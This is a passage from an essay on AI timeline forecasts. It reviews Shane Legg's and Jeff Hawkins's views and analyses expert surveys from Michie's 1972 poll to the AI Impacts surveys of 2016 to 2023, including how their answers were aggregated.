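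Opinions of the theory are mixed. Rutt told Hawkins that most neuroscientists probably accept the single repeated algorithm to some degree, though not in Hawkins's strong form, and Hawkins agreed that nature adjusts the circuit from place to place. The 2019 post praises the theory and predicts brain-inspired AI slightly sooner because of it, but calls the account of abstract thought sketchy and notes how many people claim to understand the secrets of the brain. *How does the brain work?*, a later post on Jurvetson's blog, admires the neuroscience but says that Hawkins goes wrong when he speculates about artificial brains. Legg was less enthusiastic, calling *On Intelligence* a fun read that introduced existing ideas to outsiders and contained nothing very original.

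### Legg and 2028

Legg began his forecast by extrapolating fifty years of supercomputer speeds in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back. The remaining question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

For some of them he looked to the brain. Reinforcement learning in the brain already made sense to him, but the cortex didn't, and he expected progress there to be slow for three reasons. Better wiring diagrams were coming, but wiring alone explains little. Researchers had limited means of observing the cortex at work. Even with better observations, someone would still need to come up with a useful concept of what it was doing. He suspected that for at least five years neuroscientists who studied the cortex would be of little use to people building AGI. He guessed that within ten years machine learning researchers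 would instead produce models powerful enough to "fill the role of cortex".

That was a good forecast. Large language models appeared around the end of the ten years, and nobody built them from a theory of how the cortex works. Legg's list of promising methods was less accurate, since it included deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, which today's language models don't use.

In 2009, Legg gave his forecast for roughly human-level AGI as a probability distribution. The most likely year was about 2025, the average was 2028, and he put 90 percent of the probability between 2018 and 2036. A tail of late dates pulled the average up, so his year of even odds was probably around 2027, though people often quote it as 2028. In a 2011 interview, he did give 2028 as his 50 percent year. TIME reports that he says he first made the prediction more than two decades ago.

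The researcher Carl Shulman objected to the narrow range in a comment under the post. He argued that anyone 90 percent sure of an 18-year window needs to explain why other informed people disagree, and he named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT as one who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that the ones he had asked gave estimates like his own, though he admitted they were probably a biased selection. Shulman's argument is stronger, since a handful of people who share an unusual interest may agree because of what drew them to it.

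Legg has since said more exactly what he is predicting. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025) he defined *minimal AGI* as a system able to do, at a minimum, "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He would test for it in two stages:

- The system takes a large collection of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, on which the testers know how people typically perform. If it falls short on any of them, it is not minimal AGI.
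- A team then spends a month or more looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system. If it finds such a task, the system fails.

To pass this test, a system needs to do only what most people can, but failing at a single ordinary task disqualifies it, even if it does brilliant mathematics. Legg uses *full AGI* to mean a machine that covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

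The year Legg considered most likely has now passed. In September 2026 he still gave a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the Financial Times. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, had announced that the AGI era had begun. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed, and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work. In 2009 he had predicted that skeptics would deny AGI when it came, and he now denies that it has arrived. OpenAI competes with his employer, however, and neither side is a neutral judge.

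Keeping the same date for so long is less cautious than it looks. Suppose Legg's 2009 forecast was a smooth curve with its peak in 2025 and its midpoint around 2027. Nearly half of its probability falls before September 2026, when human-level AI had still not arrived. Rescaling the remaining probability gives only about a 30 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2028. To say 50 percent at that point, Legg must have become more optimistic about the remaining years than he was in 2009, presumably because of what AI models can now do.

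### Does machine intelligence need a theory of the cortex?

In 2019 Hawkins described real neurons as prediction engines that work in time, said that artificial networks had nothing like them, and added, "I don't think you can build intelligence without them". Language models test this fairly directly, because they learn by predicting the next piece of text, but their artificial neurons have no dendrites or spike timing. Hawkins was right that prediction is important but wrong that it had to come from anything like a cortical neuron, unless he would deny that these systems are intelligent at all. He could, but that would make no difference to a survey that defines its milestone by the work a machine can do.

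Legg made the positive argument in 2023 without referring to the brain, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. A theoretical design from his student days combined an ideal sequence predictor with search and a reward signal, which in theory produced a very general agent. If so, a good enough predictor is already much of the way to AGI.

Still, the success of language models shows only that the things they already do didn't require a theory of the cortex. The best argument that they lack something brain-like concerns memory, and Legg makes it himself. He compares a model's trained weights to the synapses of the cortex, which change slowly and store general knowledge, and its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, to working memory. People also have the hippocampus, which quickly learns specific things and retains them, such as a name heard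 the day before. Legg said in 2023 that language models had nothing between the weights and the context window to do this. He thought the brain separates fast, specific learning from slow, general learning because the two conflict, and he expected that closing the gap would take a new architecture as well as larger models.

In December 2025 he still counted continual learning among the models' main weaknesses. A person who starts a new job isn't expected to know everything but gets better at it over months, and the models were poor at that. They were also unreliable at visual reasoning, such as judging that a car looks smaller because it is farther away.

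Hawkins has a possible explanation of how people learn new things without forgetting old ones. In his theory, a neuron learns a new pattern by growing synapses on one branch, which leaves the patterns on its other branches intact. An artificial network stores everything in shared weights, so training it on something new can damage what it learned before. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the 2023 interview, made the related point that language models train on far more text than any person will encounter in a lifetime. The brain evidently can learn more from less data, and a theory of the cortex might explain how.

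Two people with little else in common, one of whom doesn't think much of the other's book, point to the same kind of gap, which is better evidence than either view alone. But engineers may not have to fill that gap the way the brain does. Legg suggests storing new information in a separate system that the model can search, and gradually training it into the weights. This copies the division of labor between the hippocampus and the cortex without requiring knowledge of how either one works inside. In 2009 he had similarly valued neuroscience as a source of hints, since knowing that the brain learns from rewards, for example, leaves fewer designs to try.

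Legg said in both interviews that he saw no fundamental obstacle. In September 2026 Google DeepMind opened an institute for essays on AGI, with Legg as one of its directors. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's opening essay, according to which current systems still fail at some basic tasks but "we expect those gaps to be ...". If continual learning remains unsolved for many years while everything else improves, Hawkins's position will look much stronger. For now, a neuroscientist's doubt that anyone will explain the cortex this century is not in itself a reason to expect human-level machines late.

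## Polls of AI researchers from 1972 to 2013

Donald Michie wanted to know what a whole field expected, whereas Markram, Hawkins and Legg each gave only their own view. Michie had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war, and by 1972 he was running the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh. He thought there was no objective way yet to predict how fast machine intelligence would develop, so he collected opinions.

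### Michie's 67 computer scientists

Michie first tried his questions on a small group he had brought to Lake Como, Italy, in June 1972 to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. He gave each of them two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last (Powell, 2023, *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*). He then polled the 67 computer scientists, who worked in or near the field, and published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973).

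The main question was how many years it would take to get a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The possible answers seem to have been 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reports that 27 percent chose 20 years or less, 32 percent chose 20 to 50 years and 42 percent chose more than 50. Müller and Bostrom give 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 percent for the five answers, but these add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. Converted to percentages, they come to 29, 31 and 40 for the same three ranges, close to Muehlhauser's figures.

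The middle respondent therefore chose 50 years, or 2022. This median is rough because the survey offered no option between 20 and 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that people who expected 35 years may have rounded up. Michie also didn't ask respondents how confident they were.

Grace argues that Michie's respondents did not deserve early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism, since they expected a longer wait than the people in almost every later survey. Some individuals, such as Herbert Simon, did earn it. Criticism of the field may have made Michie's respondents more cautious. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a book attacking AI research in 1972, and the mathematician James Lighthill was preparing the report that the British government used to justify ending support for it at all but two universities.

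Michie also asked how soon machine intelligence would contribute to brain studies and vice versa, but he published the answers only as curves on a small graph and did not discuss them. He gave more space to a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

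The respondents who chose 20 years or less had turned out to be wrong by 1992. Those who chose 50 years had until 2022. ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of that year, but few people would say it had the intelligence of an adult, so about 59 percent of the respondents were too optimistic. But if Legg is right that there is an even chance of a machine with ordinary human abilities by 2028, the median answer from 1972 may turn out to be only a few years too early.

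### AI@50 and the people who said "never"

Muehlhauser knows of no other expert poll on the subject until 2005. He attributes this gap to how few experts talked about human-level machines as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because the earlier optimism had failed so publicly. Bainbridge's 2005 poll appears in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). The poll's 26 respondents had contributed to reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science might converge, and few of them worked in AI. Bainbridge asked when we would have the knowledge and computing power to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The median answer was 2085.

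A year later, the AI@50 conference brought the surviving participants of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, back to Dartmouth College. Other AI researchers, a few theorists, and a group of graduate students funded by the US military's research agency also attended. The audience voted on wireless handsets. One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", wording that echoes John McCarthy and colleagues' proposal for the original workshop.

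| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

More people answered "never" in the AI@50 poll than in any other poll from this period. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have taken the question to be partly about whether machines could be conscious.

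Another vote from the same day supports the second caution. The organizers asked when we would understand the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organized, well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of 110 voters, 46 percent said within 50 years and only 15 people said never. If all 110 were among the 123 who had answered the question about every aspect of intelligence, then of the 50 people who said never to that question, at most 13 skipped the one about architecture and at most 15 said never to both. That leaves at least 22 people who believed that we would one day know enough about the brain to simulate human thought, but that machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence. Perhaps they thought intelligence involved more than thought, such as feeling or awareness, or doubted that anyone would put the knowledge to use. Either way, their "never" is weak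 evidence that they doubted machines could do people's jobs.

### Two conferences on general AI

The next poll, reported in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), asked for probabilities. It surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) held in Washington in March 2009. Six were PhD students and one was a patent attorney, but all except four said they were doing AI research. People who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI, as AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes.

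Respondents estimated when machines would reach four milestones: doing as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, surpassing humans altogether, and passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. The 50 percent date was 2030 for the third-grade milestone and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

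When some respondents asked which Turing test the pollsters meant, they were told to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one with tricks. Respondents also disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, since a machine that could do the science would have to hide its superiority to pass for a person. Another suggested that better language processing might get a machine through a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a third-grader. This was a good guess, since by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was passing exams written for much older students, well before the median date for the third-grade milestone.

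They were less perceptive about money. When asked how their dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year (or $1 billion, on some copies, because of a typing error), they moved them by only a few years. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several thought that huge sums would slow it by turning scholars into fundraisers and administrators. Companies have since improved language models largely by spending enormous amounts on computing, though in fairness to the respondents, nobody in 2009 had the design those models use.

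The second conference was Winter Intelligence, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) collected 35 responses there, a rate of about 41 percent. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science or engineering, six in philosophy, and the rest in other subjects or business. The milestone was a machine that could replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that require social skills, common sense or scientific creativity.

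| Chance that the machine exists | Median year | Middle half of answers | Earliest and latest year given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2020 to 2030 | 2015 and 2080 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 to 2080 | 2030 and 3050 |
| 90% | 2150 | 2100 to 2250 | 2050 and 10,000 |

These figures leave out two people whose answers implied that such a machine was impossible. Respondents agreed much more closely about when the machine first became a serious possibility than about when it became nearly certain. The middle half of the answers spans 10 years in the first row and 150 years in the last.

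Respondents also said how closely they expected the first such machine to resemble a brain. Eight expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation, 12 expected a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one, related to the brain as a plane is to a bird. When asked what would convince them that human-level machines were less than five years away, several named the emulation of an animal, such as a dog or a monkey. Only one named agreement that we understood the core algorithms of the human brain.

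One question asked whether IBM's Watson computer would beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in a match held within weeks of the poll. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5 percent chance, and it won. That was a respectable forecast. Someone who had said 90 percent would have looked better, but a single quiz can't show who was the better judge. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended treating the whole poll with great caution.

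Three more polls from these years used other methods. The entrepreneur Bruce Klein ran a one-question online poll in 2007 asking when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, and got 888 replies. In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people about a narrower milestone, AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The economist Robin Hanson asked around ten AI experts how far their own specialties had moved toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years.

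About half of the answers to Hanson's question fell between 5 and 10 percent, and only one specialty still short of human level got an answer of 10 percent or more. At that pace, most specialties would need more than 200 years to get from nothing to human level. Experts know the past of their own specialty better than the future of AI, which is an advantage of this method, but the method assumes that progress is steady. That assumption was badly wrong for at least one specialty, because language software was clumsy when Hanson was asking and could hold a fluent conversation about ten years later.

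| Poll | People | 10% year | 50% year or single answer | 90% year | Wait for the middle date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | | 2022 | | 50 years |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 | | 2085 | | 80 years |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | | After 2056 | | More than 50 years |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 | | 2030 to 2050 | | 23 to 43 years |
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | 31 years |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 | 39 years |
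| Kruel, 2011 to 2012 | 37 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 | About 23 years |

Bainbridge and AI@50 have the longest predicted waits, and their respondents were mostly not working on general AI. But those two polls also set the most demanding milestones, an equivalent of the human brain in one and every aspect of human intelligence in the other. The table can't separate the effect of the respondents from the effect of the questions.

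### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom tried to get around this by asking four groups the same question. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI, which they defined as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they contacted 549 people and received 170 responses. Anyone who belonged to two groups received one questionnaire and counted in both.

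| Group | Who they were | Responses | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | Participants in two 2012 conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
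| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People quote the most-cited authors more than any other group, but some secondary sources get their figures wrong. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists them as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all the groups combined. The published paper and the poll's own website, PT-AI, both give 2024, 2050 and 2070. The most-cited authors therefore expected even odds by 2050, not 2040.

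The combined figure of 2040 is skewed toward the AGI participants, who supplied 42 percent of the responses and were the only group to give that year. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050, and the average of the four medians is 2047. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the date as "around 2040-2050", which is fairer than the single year.

The groups differed less than their backgrounds would suggest. Many of the PT-AI participants were philosophers and other theorists who distrusted claims of easy progress, yet their 50 percent year was two years earlier than that of the most-cited engineers and scientists. Skeptics may have chosen not to respond. Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to fill in the form and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super–intelligence is misguided". To check, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and urged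 them by personal email to respond. Three did. Two were from the most-cited group and put the 50 percent year well before their group's median, while the third, from PT-AI, put it 55 years after that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but they could hardly have detected one with only three replies.

The poll's median respondent also gave a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75 percent chance that they would within 30 years. The 30-year figure was 90 percent among the AGI participants and 50 percent among the most-cited authors. On average, respondents gave a 31 percent probability that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad, but the Greek and most-cited groups put it at about 20 percent.

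These answers seem consistent with a poll that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni took a few years later, though some people see a conflict. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67.5 percent of his 80 respondents expected superintelligence in more than 25 years, and another 25 percent said never. If the most-cited authors thought HLMI had an even chance by 2050 and superintelligence an even chance within 30 years of that, most of them would also have said "more than 25 years."

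### What they thought would get us there

Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, to make people think about what the task involved before estimating dates. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked.

| Approach | In plain terms | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | Theories of how people think | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | Separate modules for things like memory and planning, joined in one system | 42.0% |
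| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | Methods that the brain turns out to use | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | Networks of simple units that learn from examples | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | More calculations per second | 37.3% |
| Large-scale datasets | Much more material to learn from | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | AI that learns and acts through a body | 34.9% |
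| Unknown methods | Something nobody has thought of yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | A software copy of a particular brain | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms | Programs improved by variation and selection | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | Reasoning from explicit facts and rules | 21.3% |
| No method | Nothing will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Large language models came from the fourth, fifth and sixth items on this list: neural networks, trained on very large datasets with fast hardware. Fewer than 40 percent of respondents ticked each of these. More ticked cognitive science and integrated architectures, which have contributed much less since. The AGI-09 respondents had made a similar mistake. They strongly favored designs that combined several approaches, and no single approach, including neural networks, had strong support from more than a few of them.

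Only 3 of the 170 respondents gave biology, physiology or neuroscience as their main discipline, while 107 gave computer science, so the enthusiasm for neuroscience came almost entirely from outside the field. The 42 percent figure shows that AI researchers hoped to borrow algorithms from the brain, but not whether the people studying the brain expected to have any ready for them. It isn't clear how to judge whether that hope was fulfilled. Artificial neural networks were inspired by neurons, but that inspiration was decades old by 2012, and the option on the form seems to refer to algorithms neuroscientists had yet to find.

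The question also measured opinions only roughly. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 7 said that HLMI would never reach a 50 percent chance. So at least 23 people either left the date blank or thought HLMI would more likely than not arrive eventually, even though no method would contribute to it. Some of them probably meant that no single method would be enough. Müller and Bostrom found no link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, so people who expected HLMI to come from copying the brain did not give noticeably earlier or later dates than others.

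### When the 10 percent years arrived

The 10 percent years in the four groups ran from 2020 to 2024. By 2024, chatbots could write short programs, draft contracts, translate well and explain most things a student might ask about, but no machine could do most human professions. Chatbots could not do physical work or be left alone with an office job for months, as a new employee can.

The definition is open to interpretation. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one anonymous respondent asked whether a set of systems, each built for a single profession, would count. If so, the respondent thought the target might already have been reached, depending on how finely professions were divided. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer wasn't sure what "most human professions" meant and expected the list of professions to have changed completely by the time HLMI came, if it ever did. Still, AI researchers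 at the time did not treat the milestone as already reached. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about their stricter version of HLMI, and the combined forecast gave it a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

So the machine had not come by the 10 percent year. This does not make the forecast wrong, because anyone who gives an event a 10 percent chance by 2022 is also giving a 90 percent chance that it won't have happened by then. Compare that person with a skeptic who gave it 1 percent. If you had thought the two equally credible beforehand, then after 2022 passed without the machine, the probability you should give to the skeptic's view is

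0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52

This is barely more than the 50 percent you started with. If the machine had arrived, the same calculation would have favored the optimist by ten to one. That would have been much stronger evidence, but not proof, since the optimist had also thought its arrival unlikely.

To find out whether people's 10 percent forecasts come true about one time in ten, you need many separate events. Having 170 respondents doesn't help, because they were all forecasting the same event and would have been lucky or unlucky together.

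The forecast does need a small correction once the date has passed, as Legg's did. Treat the combined medians as one person's curve, with 10 percent by 2022 and 50 percent by 2040. Once 2022 is over, the first 10 percent is gone, and the chance of HLMI by 2040 becomes

(50 − 10) / (100 − 10) ≈ 44 percent

The year of even odds moves from 2040 to about 2044. This correction accounts only for the absence of a human-level machine, but by 2022 respondents could also see how far AI had come. Someone who had expected nothing like ChatGPT before 2035 would have good reason to move the date more than four years earlier, while someone who in 2012 had expected fluent chatbots by 2018 might move it later. Müller and Bostrom did not ask what progress their respondents expected along the way, so we can't tell which expectation was more typical.

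## The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

Most of the people in Müller and Bostrom's poll had attended a conference on general AI or on its philosophy. In 2016 AI Impacts began polling a broader group, everyone who had recently published at the leading machine learning conferences. It repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions, and another team ran a similar one in 2019. The paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which the survey's leader, Katja Grace, wrote in 2025 to defend the method.

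The most commonly quoted result is that researchers surveyed in 2023 saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. In the same survey, the date for full automation of labor (FAOL), which sounds like nearly the same event, was 2116. Both dates depend heavily on how the pollsters asked the question and combined the answers.

### Who answered, and which questions they saw

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which went to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, in 2015. The 2022 survey drew its sample from the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey added three more and a journal.

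| Survey | People contacted | Responses | Response rate | HLMI answers | FAOL answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | Authors from two conferences | 352 | 21% | 259 | 97 |
| June to August 2022 | A random half of the authors from the same two | 738 | 17% | 461 | 202 |
| October 2023 | Authors from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 1,714 | 774 |

The 2016 counts of HLMI and FAOL answers are from before the pollsters removed unusable ones.

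In 2023 AI Impacts tested whether offering money would raise its survey's response rate. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

The surveys chose people by their publications, so they included many with no particular stake in the question. In 2023 only 7.6 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have produced the results, but most of the answers came from people who had not studied the question closely. Respondents took a median of about 16 minutes to complete the whole survey.

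Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and did not respond in 2023. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as researchers in general. Industry researchers may have known more about what the largest companies were building, but most such characteristics had no significant link to the dates people gave. Region of education was an exception, as people who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They were also slightly less likely to respond, but correcting for this would make the overall date only about a year earlier, because they already supplied nearly two-fifths of the answers.

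The survey randomly assigned each respondent to either the HLMI question or the FAOL question, and more than twice as many got HLMI. Each question had a fixed-probabilities form (asking for years) and a fixed-years form (asking for probabilities), making four versions of the main question. Since nobody chose their own version, a large difference between the answers to two versions must come from the questions, not the respondents.

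Few people answered each question because most respondents saw fewer than half of the questions. Those who saw a question answered it 96 percent of the time on average. Some critics noticed the low counts and wrongly concluded that respondents were skipping questions.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts turned thousands of these into a single forecast in four steps.

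1. It plotted each person's three pairs as points. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. These were the median answers to the fixed-probabilities form in 2023, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the data published by AI Impacts.
2. It fitted a gamma curve to the points by choosing the shape and scale that made the squared errors as small as possible. If F(t) is the curve's probability of HLMI within t years, the quantity to minimize is (0.1 − F(5))² + (0.5 − F(20))² + (0.9 − F(50))². A curve with shape 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years does well here. It gives 10, 50 and 88 percent. The last figure is slightly off because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points.
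3. For every future year, it read the probability off each person's curve and took the mean: P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
4. It looked up the years in which this average curve reached 10 percent, 50 percent and so on.

The pollsters put answers to the fixed-years form through the same steps, which let them combine answers from people who gave years with those from people who gave probabilities.

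The average can be a forecast that hardly any respondent would give. If one respondent gives HLMI a 90 percent chance by 2047 and another gives it 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, though neither thinks the odds are even. The combined curve therefore reflects disagreement among respondents as well as each respondent's own uncertainty.

This matters most for the 10 percent year. The 2023 curve reached 10 percent in 2027, four years after the survey. The median respondent asked for a year put the 10 percent point five years away, and the median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI within ten years. The combined date is earlier than either because a minority expected HLMI very soon and pulled the average up. If one researcher in five gave HLMI an even chance by 2027 and the rest gave it none, the average would be 10 percent.

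Averaging probabilities deals sensibly with people who answer "never". In 2023 AI Impacts recorded that answer as 100 million years. The mean of the raw answers for the 90 percent year was about 457,000 years, which is what four such entries among 875 would produce. But in an average of probabilities, a person who answers "never" contributes zero in every year that matters.

Adamczewski found a different fault in the second step. When a gamma curve can't fit all three points, the method tends to match two of them and ignore the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90 percent chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 percent. At least 15 percent of the fits were very poor in this way. When Adamczewski refitted the data with flexible curves that pass through every point, the combined forecast barely changed, so the poor fits don't explain the dates that people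 quote.

### The dates from four surveys

The table gives the years in which each combined forecast reached 10 and 50 percent.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2019 (easier milestone) | | 2060 | | |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year and the date for FAOL became 26 years later, even though the first large language models appeared in that period.

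The 2019 survey suggests that some researchers may even have become more pessimistic. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML; 524 responded, and 296 gave usable forecasts. Their milestone was machines that could collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This milestone is easier to reach than HLMI, so you would expect an earlier date, but the forecast probability reached 50 percent in 2060.

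To compare this fairly with 2016, Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the older answers with their own method, which takes the median shape and median scale of the respondents' curves instead of averaging the curves. That changed the 2016 date from 2061 to 2058. The difference between 2058 and 2060 was not statistically significant. Respondents may have become slightly more pessimistic since 2016, or they may not have paid much attention to the definition.

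Zhang and colleagues also went back to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. They got 84 responses and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier answers. These people saw the original HLMI definition in the same form as before. Their combined 50 percent year moved from 2062 to 2076, which put HLMI 11 years further away than in their forecast three years earlier.

Changes in wording or respondents cannot explain that shift, so it is better evidence about whether researchers changed their minds than a comparison of two separate samples. But the group had only 49 people, and the shift was not statistically significant. It also did not reflect a general loss of faith in AI, since the newly contacted researchers expected several short-term milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, and they expected AI's first bestselling novel at least 15 years sooner.

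The large change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two widely publicized open letters warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

AI Impacts had also changed whom it surveyed, but the new respondents almost certainly didn't cause the shift. In 2023, researchers who had published at the two original conferences and those who had published elsewhere gave HLMI dates only about three months apart. Among people who received the fixed-probabilities form, the average answer, after trimming the extremes, fell by 12.5 years (95 percent confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). For the job of AI researcher, it fell by almost 22 years.

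Researchers had become much more optimistic about when machines could do all tasks, but not about individual tasks. For the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates could not have moved earlier by as much.

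Researchers' forecast dates did not differ significantly by citation count or years in the field, but they differed greatly by where the researchers had studied. In 2016 the forecast for those who had been undergraduates in Asia reached a 50 percent chance after 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Grace and colleagues did not explain this difference.

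In 2023, respondents gave a median 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a median 60 percent chance within 30 years. Like Müller and Bostrom's respondents, they thought a sudden leap was possible but unlikely.

### Why "every job" came 69 years after "every task"

In 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance that they would be able to do every job by 2116. The two dates were also more than 60 years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

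These dates are in the wrong order. A machine that can do every task can also do every job, so HLMI cannot come before FAOL, as AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) points out. The wording of FAOL is, if anything, more lenient, because it requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, while HLMI requires machines that can already do the work.

Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But the software assigned the questions at random, so the FAOL and HLMI groups should have had much the same opinions. Something about the questions made them answer differently.

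One difference is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science will continue "without major negative disruption." Someone who worries about a world war might therefore give a later date for FAOL. But this can't account for much of the gap. In the combined forecasts, HLMI had a better than even chance of arriving by 2051, while FAOL had only a 20 percent chance. If the instruction were the only cause, respondents would have to believe that disasters would stop or delay the machines in at least three-fifths of the cases where they would otherwise arrive by then.

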